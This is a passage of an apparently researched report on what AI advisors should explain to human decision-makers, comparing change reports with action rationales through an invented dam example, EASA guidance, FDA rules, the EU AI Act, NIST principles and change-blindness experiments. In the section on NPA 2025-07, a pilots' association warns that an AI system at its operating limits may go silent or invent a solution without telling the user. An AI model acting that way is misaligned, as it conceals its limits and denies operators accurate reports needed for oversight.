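# What an AI advisor must explain: what has changed, and why it advises an action

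## What is an AI advisor, and what does it have to explain?

An AI advisor is a computer system that recommends an action to a person, who makes the final decision. Examples include mission planners in aviation and software that proposes medical diagnoses. *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2022) presents this arrangement as a loop in which the system queries its sensors and generates a suggestion, and a human evaluates the suggestion and then approves or vetoes it. Explanations matter at the evaluation step, because a person with no grounds for judging a suggestion can only obey it or ignore it.

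An AI advisor differs from a system that acts alone and from a display that only reports. *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020) gives the example of automated pricing software, which sets a price without asking anybody. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that plans and carries out an exploration task, then answers a supervisor's questions in a debriefing. An explanation at that point may improve the next mission, but it can no longer change the decision. A display that only reports, such as a river gauge on a screen, recommends nothing, so there is no advice to justify.

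A system can switch between advising and acting while it is running. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three research programmes on military teams of people and machines, mentions agents that take over a plan when the human is overloaded or too slow to react. During that time, the agent is not an advisor. Nunes and Jannach use a wider term, "advice-giving systems", which also includes the recommenders of online shops. The advisors in this report watch a situation that keeps changing, so their advice can reverse within a morning.

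### The reservoir

In this report's running example, which is invented, an operator runs a dam above a town. The reservoir supplies water in dry months, and the empty space at the top catches floods. Holding water protects the supply but leaves less space for floods. Releasing water restores that space but raises the river downstream and drains water the town may need in summer. The advisor uses rain forecasts, the reservoir level and river gauge readings. At 06:00 it recommends holding. The operator agrees, turns to other work and comes back at 09:00 to find that it now recommends releasing.

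Before she opens a gate she needs to know several things:

- What changed, and since when? Perhaps the forecast track of a storm has moved onto the land that drains into the reservoir. The starting time matters, since a colleague who last looked at midnight has missed more than she has.
- How sure is the new assessment?
- What does the system forecast next, for the reservoir and for the river at the town?
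- Why does releasing beat holding? Both have costs, and holding was the better choice three hours ago, or so it seemed.
- What would reverse the advice again? The storm might veer off, or a tributary below the dam might rise so far that the town cannot take any more water from upstream.

The second item involves several questions. *AI Transparency and Explainability* (2022), a chapter by a committee of the US National Academies, uses a scheme by Mica Endsley and Debra Jones that separates uncertainty about the data, their meaning, the future and the outcome of the decision. At the dam, a gauge may be stuck or its readings may arrive late, the software may mistake sensor noise for rising inflow, or the storm forecast may be wrong. Even with a perfect forecast, the release may come too late to make enough room. A single confidence percentage combines all four kinds, so the operator can't tell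 whether the uncertainty comes from a gauge, which someone could go and check, or from the storm, which the operator can do nothing about.

The list suits this operator but would not suit everyone. In *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork*, Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues (2021) draw on their work on aircraft maintenance to argue that designers should first study the user's task, then use it to decide what to explain, why, how and when. They would leave out anything the task does not require, because extra information overloads people. Law and technical standards add further requirements, which the next section covers.

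### Situation awareness and agent transparency

By 09:00 the operator has partly lost what researchers who study how people work with machines call situation awareness. Endsley's 1988 definition, which the National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022) adopts, has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting how they will stand in the near future. The operator reads the reservoir level and the forecast (perception), sees that the coming water exceeds the empty space (comprehension), and works out roughly when the reservoir will be full (projection). The levels build on each other, so an operator who has not read the gauge cannot project well.

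There is decent evidence that the concept describes something real. The National Academies cite a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies, in several domains, in which situation awareness predicted performance. Because this is a count of positive results made by the concept's originator, it is better evidence that the link exists than of how strong it is. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) also identifies attention and working memory as critical limits on what an operator can acquire and interpret. The memory limit matters for the 09:00 problem because the operator's picture of 06:00 now exists mainly in her memory.

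Endsley's levels describe what a person knows. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report from the US Army Research Laboratory, worked out what an intelligent agent (a robot or a piece of software with some independence) should display so that a person can know it. Their model also has three levels:

- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and intentions, and the action it proposes.
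- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind the action, including the constraints on it and the trade-offs between alternatives.
- Level 3 covers projections: the likely consequences, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty of these estimates.

In their report's example of level 2, an agent recommends sending an unmanned vehicle that is not the closest one to the target. On the map, larger icons mark the vehicles that would arrive soonest, and the opacity of each icon shows how well that vehicle's equipment fits the task. The operator can see at a glance that the closest vehicle lacks the right equipment.

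Unlike Endsley's levels, these do not have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, not the reasoning. The aim is for people to accept accurate advice and override inaccurate advice, not to raise their trust. If a display reveals that an agent is unreliable, people should trust the agent less. Accepting inaccurate advice is overreliance, and a persuasive display can encourage it.

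Suppose the dam's advisor follows this model faithfully. At 06:00 the screen shows the advice to hold, the reasons for it, and the forecast with its uncertainty. At 09:00 it shows the advice to release, the reasons, and the new forecast. Each screen is complete by the model's standard, but neither shows what changed between them. The operator has to work that out from memory, which she can do only if she noticed the relevant figure at 06:00. The only history in the model is the agent's past performance, which helps a person judge how reliable the agent is. A designer could reasonably include a display of what is new under "current state", but the model's three levels don't require one.

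The 2018 review extends the model into a "dynamic" version, with loops connecting the agent's goals, reasoning and projections. A change of plan alters the constraints the agent must satisfy, new reasoning produces a new projection, and a failed projection sends the agent back to planning. These loops trace how a change spreads through the agent's own decision process, regardless of when the person last looked at the screen.

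An experiment in the same review suggests that adding timestamps may not fix this. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles with RoboLeader, a software agent that recommended route changes. They chose better routes, and deferred to the agent less complacently, when its message included a reason, such as dense fog ahead. When the message also included the time at which the information had arrived ("1 hour"), their results fell back to about the level of people who got no reason. The review's explanation, that the time was ambiguous and hard to interpret, is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate that cause. (In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the reasons seemed to harm people prone to complacency more than they helped anyone.) Even a clear timestamp gives only the age of a fact, so the operator still has to work out whether the fact is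 new to her.

### Change report and action rationale

The missing piece can be called a change report, the part of an explanation that states what has changed since a specified earlier time. An action rationale is the part that states why the system recommends this action rather than another. Chen and colleagues' second level largely specifies the action rationale.

If the advisor tells the operator only that the forecast inflow has risen since 06:00, she still does not know what to do. More inflow is a reason to release water early and make room, but it is also a reason to hold water back if the same storm is about to swell the tributary below the dam and the town's flood peak is only hours away. Which action the change supports depends on the space left in the reservoir and the state of the river downstream, and neither of those has to have changed since 06:00.

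If the advisor gives her only the rationale, she doesn't learn why the advice changed. "Release now, because the reservoir will otherwise fill before the storm has passed" may be an excellent reason, but it doesn't explain why the same reason didn't apply at 06:00. The forecast may have changed since then. A faulty gauge may have started working again, in which case the earlier advice rested on bad data and she may want to review her other decisions based on it. Or a colleague may have changed a setting in the software while the river stayed the same. The rationale reads the same in all three cases, and it may rest mostly on facts that are not new, such as a reservoir that was already nearly full at dawn.

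The two parts are also needed at different times. The advice may stay at "release" from 09:00 until noon while the reason for it shifts from the storm to a failing gate. An operator who sees no new recommendation has no cue to look again, so a change report is useful even when the advice stays the same. The rationale, unlike a list of changes, can expose an assumption that the decision-maker can correct. The 2018 review gives the abstract example of an agent that plans around several constraints, one of which the operator recognises as unimportant because of information the agent lacks. At the dam, that constraint might be a limit on releases that protects a riverside building site, when the operator knows that the crew left last week.

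Steven Wark and colleagues built a system that can explain in both directions, for one person supervising more than a dozen autonomous vehicles. They described it in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), the papers of a workshop that Madumal, Singh and colleagues organised. The system records where each piece of information came from and what each component did with it, so it can trace a change forward to its consequences or an altered output back to its causes. In the first case they built, when an intelligence report is updated, the system suggests that the operator reassess an air vehicle's task and explains why in a spoken narrative. The paper shows that software can generate such accounts automatically, but it doesn't report a trial of whether they help operators make better decisions.

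A change report also doesn't fit neatly into the field's usual categories. The National Academies distinguish display transparency, a real-time view of what the system is doing, from explainability, a retrospective account of the logic behind an action or recommendation. The committee expects people to rely on the real-time display when they decide under time pressure, and expects explanations mostly to improve their understanding for later occasions. A change report is retrospective too, but the operator needs it at 09:00, before she decides. Because a flood takes hours to build, she probably also has time for a short rationale, unlike a pilot with an engine fire.

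### Contrastive explanation, distribution shift and the Shapley value

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" by giving only the differences that decide between the two. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Its first main finding is that people ask for explanations of this kind: they want to know why one event happened instead of another they expected, even if they don't mention the other. The answer can therefore be short. To explain why a classifier labelled a picture "beetle" instead of "spider", it is enough to point to the six legs, without mentioning the wings or eyes.

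Miller reports that the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber disagree that every plain "why?" implies a comparison, and think people often ask plain questions out of curiosity. They accept, though, that contrastive questions are typical when something unexpected happens, and a reversal of advice is a clear example. Their classification separates two questions that the dam operator might ask. "Why release rather than hold?" compares two options at one moment, and the action rationale answers it. "Why release now, when the advice at 06:00 was to hold?" compares two moments, and to answer it the operator needs both the change report and an explanation of which changes altered the advice. A later section shows how to calculate this. Miller warns that a machine often has to guess which alternative the person has in mind, but here the alternative is the earlier advice. His review is less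 helpful for the change report, because it excludes explanations of "what happened".

Distribution shift is a change in the statistical pattern of the data a system receives. A lasting change to earlier snowmelt is probably a shift, but a single storm is not if the advisor learned from records that contain many like it. The danger is that the advice will look as confident as ever when the patterns behind it no longer hold. The National Academies list the use of AI in situations outside its training as one reason transparency matters.

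The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, divides a total effect among several causes by averaging each cause's added effect over every order in which the causes can be added. If the rain forecast and a river gauge have both changed since 06:00, the forecast's share is the average of how far it shifts the system's output when it is added first and when it is added after the gauge. SHAP, a widely used method that applies this idea to the inputs of a machine-learning model, requires only that the model can be queried from outside, as Cabour and colleagues note. The result is a share for every cause, which in Miller's terms is causal attribution. It becomes an explanation only when a person or another piece of software selects the few causes that answer the operator's question.

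## What do existing rules require an advisor to explain?

Aviation has the most detailed text on what a machine-learning system should explain to its user. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, published it in March 2024 as Issue 02 of a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. The paper sets numbered objectives for companies that want approval for a product. Objectives with the prefix EXP concern explainability, and those with HF concern human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Most objectives come with an "anticipated means of compliance", EASA's current idea of how a company could show that it has met the objective. The "end user" in these objectives is the pilot, air traffic controller or maintenance engineer who makes the decision.

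### Which objectives apply to an AI advisor?

A company's duties depend on the AI level of its system. Level 1A covers systems that don't change the user's work, such as a cockpit display that detects nearby traffic better. Level 1B covers systems that help the user make a decision, and EASA's example is an assistant that works out the best option for a diversion. An AI advisor belongs at Level 1B because the person still decides.

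At Level 2, the system makes some decisions or takes some actions itself while a human oversees it. EASA divides this level in two. In cooperation (2A), the system helps the user reach the user's own goal, with tasks divided in advance. In collaboration (2B), the system and user share a goal, can argue about strategy and can reassign tasks as they go. Level 3 systems run with little or no human intervention.

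EASA sees no need for new explanation duties at Level 1A because it considers existing guidance on interface design enough. The explainability objectives for end users begin at Level 1B. According to EASA's introductory note, the objectives on teaming between people and AI, which include HF-01 to HF-06, are for Level 2B. However, the means of compliance for HF-04 also mentions Level 2A.

EASA grades how dangerous a failure would be on a separate scale from the AI level. A simple Level 1A display can still be safety-critical. For now, EASA intends to accept machine learning only outside the most critical components.

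### Reasons for the advice: EXP-10 to EXP-17

A company starts by working out, for each output that matters to the user's task, what explanation the user needs (EXP-10). Explanations must be clear and unambiguous (EXP-11). They must also be relevant, and EXP-12 gives a practical test of relevance: the user can judge from the explanation whether the decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests six things that such an explanation might contain:

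- the goal behind the action
- "historical perspectives"
- how the system reasoned, either as a chain of causes or as steps with the weight of each factor
- the elements of the situation that the system selected and analysed
- any trade-off it made, for instance between operational needs, cost and risk
- the sources of its data

Nearly all of this is action rationale. EASA uses "historical perspectives" to mean the assumptions and context of the system's training, not the recent history of the flight. The elements of the situation come closer to a change report, but a system could list everything it took into account without marking which items are new.

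The item on data sources comes from crew practice. Two pilots may get their weather from sources that differ in values and reliability, so each needs to know which source the other used. Under this item, the operator at the dam would learn that the inflow estimate comes from an upstream gauge, but not that the gauge was out of action at 06:00.

EXP-13 covers the level of detail. EASA expects novices to need more than experts, and people in a hurry to need short explanations. It also suggests that a user who trusts the system may accept fewer details, while one with little trust may ask for more. That last suggestion is questionable, because a user who trusts the system too much is the most likely to follow bad advice, and a shorter explanation gives them less chance to notice the mistake. Another objective in the same paper, ET-02, is for companies to ensure that their systems create no risk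 of over-reliance. A design that shortens explanations for trusting users would have trouble meeting it. Where a system allows customisation, EXP-14 lets users set the level of detail themselves, which at least leaves the choice to someone who knows the job.

EXP-15 covers the timing of explanations, and EXP-16 adds that users must be able to get an explanation, or more detail, on request. Some of the explaining happens before the operation, when pilots learn in training how the system works, which helps them interpret it later. EASA calls this "latent explainability". During the operation, an explanation can come before, during or after the system's decision. For example, the crew should know before a system lowers the undercarriage, because this affects how the aircraft performs.

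Much of this timing advice assumes a system that acts, rather than one that leaves the decision to a person. EASA's guidance on urgent situations is also hard to follow. EASA says under EXP-13 that users short of time will require concise explanations, but under EXP-15 that a real-time explanation has no benefit in a time-critical situation, so a company designing a cockpit advisor could cite either passage.

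Explaining advice only on request is a particular problem when the reason for the advice changes but the advice does not, because the user has no cue to ask.

An explanation can be clear, relevant and well timed but still be wrong about how the system reached its advice. EXP-17 therefore requires companies to ensure that explanations are valid, which is close to what this report calls faithfulness. Of the five attributes of a good explanation that EASA names, validity is the only one without an anticipated means of compliance, so companies have to devise their own test.

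A British air traffic control project gives an idea of what they might choose. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin of en route UK airspace* (2026) describes AI agents that control simulated traffic and must show their plans in a form familiar to controllers. The project team cites EXP-12 and EXP-17 and expects evidence of validity to come from people assessing how well the agents plan. Experienced controllers can tell whether a plan is sensible, but they can't tell from that whether it actually drives the agent's behaviour.

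### Warnings about operating conditions: EXP-05 to EXP-07, EXP-18 and EXP-19

The objectives that deal most directly with change are about monitoring. EXP-05 requires a system to check that its inputs stay within its operating limits, which are the conditions for which the company has established the system's performance. It covers both the range of each input and the distribution of inputs. A distribution check could catch a shift that a range check would miss. For example, each day's snowmelt may look normal on its own even though the whole season has moved three weeks earlier. EXP-06 and EXP-07 require similar checks on the system's outputs and on its confidence in them.

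EXP-19 requires that when monitoring shows operating conditions are unsafe for the system, the user be told early enough to take corrective action. EXP-18 adds that training and instructions must include procedures for handling the results of monitoring, so that the user knows how to respond to a warning.

Together these objectives require a kind of change report, but only when conditions become unsafe for the system. For a flood advisor, a storm that moves onto the land above the reservoir is ordinary weather. The advisor's inputs stay inside the operating limits and its confidence may stay high, even though its advice reverses. EXP-19 would not require the advisor to point out that the storm has moved.

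Companies would already have what they need for a fuller change report, because EXP-09 requires them to record the data needed to explain, after an operation, how the system behaved and interacted with the user. A record detailed enough for an investigator should show what the system advised at 06:00 and on what data. But EASA does not require the system to use that record to brief the operator at 09:00.

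### Shared awareness and diagnosis: HF-01 to HF-06

The teaming objectives go further and build on situation awareness. HF-01 requires the system to keep its own picture of the environment, the equipment and the user's state so that it can project what comes next. EASA calls this "situation representation", explicitly to avoid personifying the AI. HF-02 requires the system to use this picture to reinforce the user's situation awareness. Because the system can monitor far more than a person needs, it should select information that suits the phase of the operation and the user's current tasks and requests.

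Under HF-03, the system must also support a shared awareness that reflects the user's own, and it must be able to correct its picture of the situation when the user asks. A system that does this well has most of what it needs to tailor a change report to one person, because it could compare the current situation with the user's last known picture and report the difference. EASA does not ask for that comparison.

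HF-04 is based on the rule that a second crew member or controller checks certain decisions before anyone carries them out. Where procedures require such a check on a decision by the AI, the system must be able to request it from the user and leave enough time to intervene. The check reduces errors, but it also keeps the second person up to date with the sequence of actions, which is why EASA wants to preserve it when one of the two is a machine.

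HF-05 deals with a user who has settled on a poor plan, since people under stress can fixate on one solution. The system should compare its own solution with the user's and, if they differ, propose alternatives. It should describe the outcomes in terms that matter to the operation, such as time, workload or distance flown, and make its reasons available. The user can reject the proposal, and the system must then act on the rejection. This is a contrastive explanation, with the user's own plan as the alternative.

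HF-06 is the closest of these objectives to a duty to explain change. In a complex and abnormal situation, the system must identify the problem, share its diagnosis, including the root cause, and propose a strategy for resolving it, with the expected operational consequences. It must also be able to consider the user's arguments. EASA's examples of abnormal situations include the loss of an external input, extreme weather, an unforeseen airspace closure, a system failure and a strike.

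Under the means of compliance for these duties, the system should work out whether it has stopped functioning, is functioning but producing inappropriate output, or could function if the information it relies on were sound. It should then trace the cause. In EASA's example, a system that gives clearances to aircraft by radio should be able to work out that the transmitter has failed and that its messages are not going out. If the best remedy is to take the AI out of service, the system should warn the user about what they will lose, including effects they might not know about.

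Suppose a gauge above the reservoir fails at 07:30. Under HF-06, the dam's advisor would report that the gauge is unreliable, find out why, suggest relying on another gauge, and explain how that affects the flood forecast. The operator would get a change report and much of an action rationale in one message.

The moving storm is a harder case because, although extreme weather is on EASA's list of abnormal situations, the means of compliance deal mainly with faults in the AI system or in the services it relies on. An ordinary forecast revision would not count as abnormal, even if it reversed the advice. HF-06 also does not require the system to report when the problem began or which earlier advice it affected.

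The larger limit is that, according to EASA's note, HF-06 applies only to collaborating systems at Level 2B, so a company that builds a plain advisor at Level 1B doesn't have to meet it. Such systems may also be years away. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, as saying that EASA expects no approvals of Level 2 systems before 2035.

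A reasonable argument for this division is that a system that shares authority can leave its human partner with a poor grasp of the situation, while a simple advisor leaves the person doing more of the work and therefore more aware. But the dam operator still loses track of the situation when she turns to other work, even though her advisor takes no actions.

### What does NPA 2025-07 change, and where does the rulemaking stand?

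The concept paper is not law, and EASA describes its objectives in the foreword as usable but not yet definitive guidance. They can already affect a company, because EASA may refer to them in an individual certification project while there are no formal rules.

EASA began turning them into rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA's terms of reference for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base it on Issue 02 of the concept paper. The proposal still focuses on Levels 1 and 2. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it covers AI assurance (the evidence that a system performs as intended), human factors and ethics.

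The proposal takes a new legal form, consisting of detailed specifications with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. The specifications apply across aviation, and EASA plans a second proposal to connect them to the existing regulations for pilots, aircraft, air traffic control and other areas. Until it does, a company can't tell from the general framework exactly what its own product must satisfy.

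EASA told Halldale that operational explainability is a key element of the proposal and that its purpose is to help operators understand the system's limitations and intervene safely. That purpose fits a warning under EXP-19 better than an explanation of why the advice changed between two moments.

EASA also told the publisher that certified systems may not, at this stage, keep learning in operation. Companies must train their models offline and introduce each new version through a controlled and documented process. This restriction would make change reports much easier to produce. If a pilot's advisor changes its recommendation mid-flight, the cause must be the data, a setting or a fault, because the model has not changed. Any change of model between flights would be on record.

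The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits than EASA proposes. It argues in the same article that humans must remain the only decision-makers and that systems whose inputs and reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical work. It also warns that an AI system at its operating limits may go silent, or invent a solution without telling the user. The objectives on monitoring and warnings address that danger, provided the monitor detects that the system has reached those limits.

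The consultation on NPA 2025-07 was to last three months, according to Unmanned Airspace. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that EASA planned to issue the second proposal in 2026. EASA has also extended the concept paper, releasing a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and taking comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning (training by reward), symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3 systems, whose human user may be remote or absent.

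In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur, EASA (2026) still presented NPA 2025-07 as a proposal. The paper also lists questions that authorities might ask companies, with those about explanations under the human role and one about data drift, a gradual form of distribution shift, under monitoring after deployment. This is a sensible way to divide an authority's work, but it makes change in the data look like a matter for the organisation rather than the person in the cockpit.

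### US clinical software

In the United States, a developer of software for clinicians can avoid regulation by making the software's advice open to review. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in final form in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion and gives many examples.

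The statute has four criteria, and the software must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic instrument or monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

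Under the fourth criterion, a developer may sell software that hides its reasons, but that software is not exempt from FDA regulation as a device. The exemption covers only advice to professionals. The FDA notes that its existing digital health policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers.

In the 2022 edition of the guidance, the FDA recommended giving clinicians what amounts to a rationale for an action and a warning about bad data. It recommended stating the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, the data it needs and how good those data must be. It also recommended a plain-language account of the algorithm's logic and of the data and clinical studies behind it. Finally, the clinician should see the relevant details of the individual patient and learn of any input that is missing, corrupted or unexpected.

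In 2022 the agency held that software giving one specific answer, instead of a set of options, went beyond supporting a clinician's judgement. It relaxed this position in January 2026, and now does not intend to enforce device requirements merely because software offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. That seems right, since adding bad options would not help anyone review the good one.

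Time pressure counts against an exemption. The FDA reasoned in 2022 that people who must decide quickly are more likely to depend on what the software tells them. The wording of the fourth criterion supports the same conclusion, because a clinician who has to act at once cannot independently review anything. EASA responds to urgency by having the explanation shortened or given afterwards. The FDA instead treats the lack of time for an explanation as a reason to scrutinize the software itself more closely, which is safer for the patient if the advice is wrong.

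None of this requires the program to report what has changed. Suppose a program recommends one antibiotic on Monday and a different one on Tuesday because a new laboratory result shows that the patient's kidneys are failing. The program then displays the kidney result, the dosing guideline and the logic that connects them. The clinician can review the full basis for Tuesday's advice, so the program can meet the fourth criterion without mentioning that the result is new or that Monday's advice was different.

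The first criterion also denies the exemption to many advisors that monitor a changing patient. A program that analyses the trace from a heart monitor is a device however well it explains its advice. The explanation condition therefore matters least where a patient's condition changes fastest, and any duty to explain would have to come from the device rules.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires a system's provider, usually the company that develops it, to make the system's operation transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. Deployers are the organisations that use the system, such as a hospital or a water authority. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and known risks. Where applicable, the instructions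 must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

Much of this information describes the system as a product and would be the same on a dry day and during a flood. Article 13 does require the instructions to describe any changes to the system and its performance that the provider had planned at the time of the first conformity assessment. That would cover a scheduled update to the dam's forecasting model, but not the storm.

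Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. The system's design must allow them to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance. They must be able to interpret its output correctly and to disregard or reverse it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which the article mentions particularly for systems that give recommendations. These provisions describe the dam operator's position at 09:00 quite well, but they let the provider decide what she sees on the screen.

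Articles 13 and 14 are law but do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. Annex III includes safety components in the supply of water, so the 2027 date could well apply to the dam's advisor.

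The explanation duties for a pilot's advisor will come mainly from the aviation rules, because the Act applies to aviation indirectly. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 14.

Article 86 also contains a right to explanation, but for people whom a decision significantly and adversely affects. They can ask the deployer for a clear account of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. A person refused a loan could use this right, but the bank employee who received the system's advice could not. Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure, so a resident whose street floods after a release from the dam could not use it either.

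### NIST's four principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out four general principles in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes (explanation). The intended audience should be able to understand these explanations (meaningful), which should correctly reflect how the system produced the output (explanation accuracy). The system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output (knowledge limits).

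NIST's explanation accuracy principle corresponds to EASA's validity, and its knowledge limits principle corresponds to the monitoring behind EXP-19. NIST's principles are voluntary and apply to one output at a time, so a system that explained its advice perfectly at 06:00 and again at 09:00 would satisfy them without connecting the two explanations.

### Change, reasons or both?

The table compares what the texts require an advisor to tell someone. A "no" for a change report means that the text doesn't explicitly require one, not that it forbids one.

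| Text | Change report | Action rationale | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, EXP-10 to EXP-17 (from Level 1B) | No | Yes | None yet |
| EASA, EXP-19 | Only for unsafe operating conditions | No | None yet |
| EASA, HF-06 (Level 2B) | In abnormal situations, with the root cause but no starting time | Yes, as a strategy and its consequences | None yet |
| US statute on clinical software | No | Yes, as a condition of exemption | Binding; the FDA guidance on it is not |
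| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Only for planned changes to the system | In part: enough to interpret the output | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | No | Yes, for the affected person | Binding |
| NIST's four principles | No | Yes | Voluntary |

The binding texts are therefore the weakest on explaining what has changed, and the only objective that covers both a diagnosis and a plan has no legal force. Most of the texts deal with a person judging a single output, who seems to need only a full set of reasons for it.

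A lawyer could argue that some of the general wording already requires an advisor to explain what has changed. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to detect unexpected performance, and it is hard for them to recognise a reversal of advice as unexpected unless they know the earlier advice and what has happened since. A provider could reply that a log of past outputs is enough, and the article does not clearly rule that out.

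The argument is stronger under EXP-10 and EXP-12, because EASA makes the necessary explanation depend on the user's task. If a company studies how operators work and finds that they return to the screen after hours away, it will have trouble claiming that they can judge a reversal from the current reasons alone. For that company, a change report would be part of a relevant explanation, even though EASA never explicitly asks for one.

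## Do people notice change themselves, and does a list of changes help them?

Most of the existing rules leave the decision-maker to notice what has changed. People do this badly, and they expect to do it well.

Psychologists call the failure to notice a visible change "change blindness". St. John and Smallman (2006) describe the usual demonstration in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, a paper on how people catch up after an interruption. A person looks at two pictures of one scene, separated by a brief blank screen, that differ in a single prominent object. Finding the difference takes time and effort because the blank screen hides the flicker that would otherwise draw the eye to the change. People can also miss events in plain view if their attention is elsewhere. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, people watched a video and counted the passes of a basketball, and most of them failed to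 see a gorilla walk into the picture, beat its chest and leave.

Once the flicker has gone, a person can find a change only by remembering the earlier scene, matching its objects to the current ones, and spotting the difference. A display of the current state, like the dam's screens at 06:00 and 09:00, doesn't show the earlier state. People often can't remember it well enough to compare, because they tend to take in only the details they need at the time.

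*Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, by Smallman and St. John, reports that people using an ordinary display of a simulated airspace correctly identified only 34% of the critical changes to aircraft. Their confidence in their ability fell by 26% after they tried the task, so they had been overconfident at first. This adds to the case against explaining change only on request, because an operator who trusts herself to notice changes has little reason to ask.

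### A table, a replay and a plain map

The best-known test of aids for noticing change comes from St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005), in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*. In it, 35 members of the public monitored a map of the airspace around a ship, which showed about 50 aircraft at any time. Each person worked through three 15-minute scenarios, which contained 36 significant changes on average. About half of these were aircraft crossing one of three range rings as they approached the ship, and a quarter were new arrivals. The rest included sudden descents, turns towards the ship and departures from an air lane. To report a change, a participant had to select the aircraft and then the attribute that had changed.

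The screen went blank without warning five times in each scenario, three times for 30 seconds and twice for two minutes. Participants rated their workload during these interruptions while the aircraft kept flying. One or two changes happened during each short interruption, and five or six during each long one.

Each participant had one of five displays:

- a plain map, with a panel of data about the selected aircraft
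- the map with a replay button, which ran everything since the start of the last interruption at 20 times normal speed
- the same replay, with a red triangle and a "pop" sound for each significant change as it went by
- no replay, but triangles and pops at the moment of each change, with the triangles staying until the participant reported it
- CHEX (Change History EXplicit), a table next to the map, which added a row with a pop for each significant change

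A CHEX row gave the time, the aircraft's number and a short description of the change. Selecting a row circled the aircraft on the map.

People with CHEX reported changes 57% faster than people with the plain map, made the fewest wrong reports and missed no changes. According to Smallman and St. John, people reported 60% of the changes with either the plain map or the plain replay, and nearly 80% with the marked replay.

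The group with triangles and no replay also missed few changes, but it made more wrong reports than any other group. These participants knew which aircraft had changed but often had to guess how, because an aircraft that has just dropped to a low altitude looks like one that has always flown low. At the dam, a message that reads only "forecast updated" would likewise leave the operator to guess how the forecast had changed.

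The plain replay was worse than no aid. Participants who had it took 32 seconds to report a change that happened during an interruption, compared with 23 seconds for those with only the map. They still used it more than 30 times in each scenario, although there were only five interruptions, and they used it as much in the last scenario as in the first. St. John and colleagues attributed this use to "naïve realism", a misplaced faith in realistic displays. Watching a replay feels more productive than guessing what changed, but the viewer is as prone to change blindness as before, the events go by at 20 times the speed, and the live situation keeps changing in the meantime.

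A replay may work better if it finds the events for the viewer. *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations* (Scott, Wan and colleagues, 2008) reports an evaluation of a timeline with an icon for each past event. Clicking an icon showed the map as it was at that moment. The timeline helped people recover from interruptions, particularly when they had missed complex changes. So the 2005 replay was probably weak because people had to search for the events themselves.

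The CHEX table listed exactly the changes that the experimenters scored, so participants could do very well by copying out its rows. Each display was tested with only about seven people, though the differences were too large to attribute to chance. The 57% and the absence of misses are best read as what a table can achieve when its filter makes no mistakes and the user's only task is to report changes.

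### The same idea in a busier task

People rarely have reporting changes as their only job, so Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting dynamic change detection*, gave a version of CHEX to people who also had to defend a ship. The 51 participants, students at Université Laval in Quebec, each played a tactical coordinator on a frigate. Each aircraft had five properties that could look threatening, such as altitude or country of origin. Participants counted the threatening properties, classified the aircraft as non-hostile, uncertain or hostile, estimated how soon each hostile aircraft would arrive, and fired missiles at the hostile ones.

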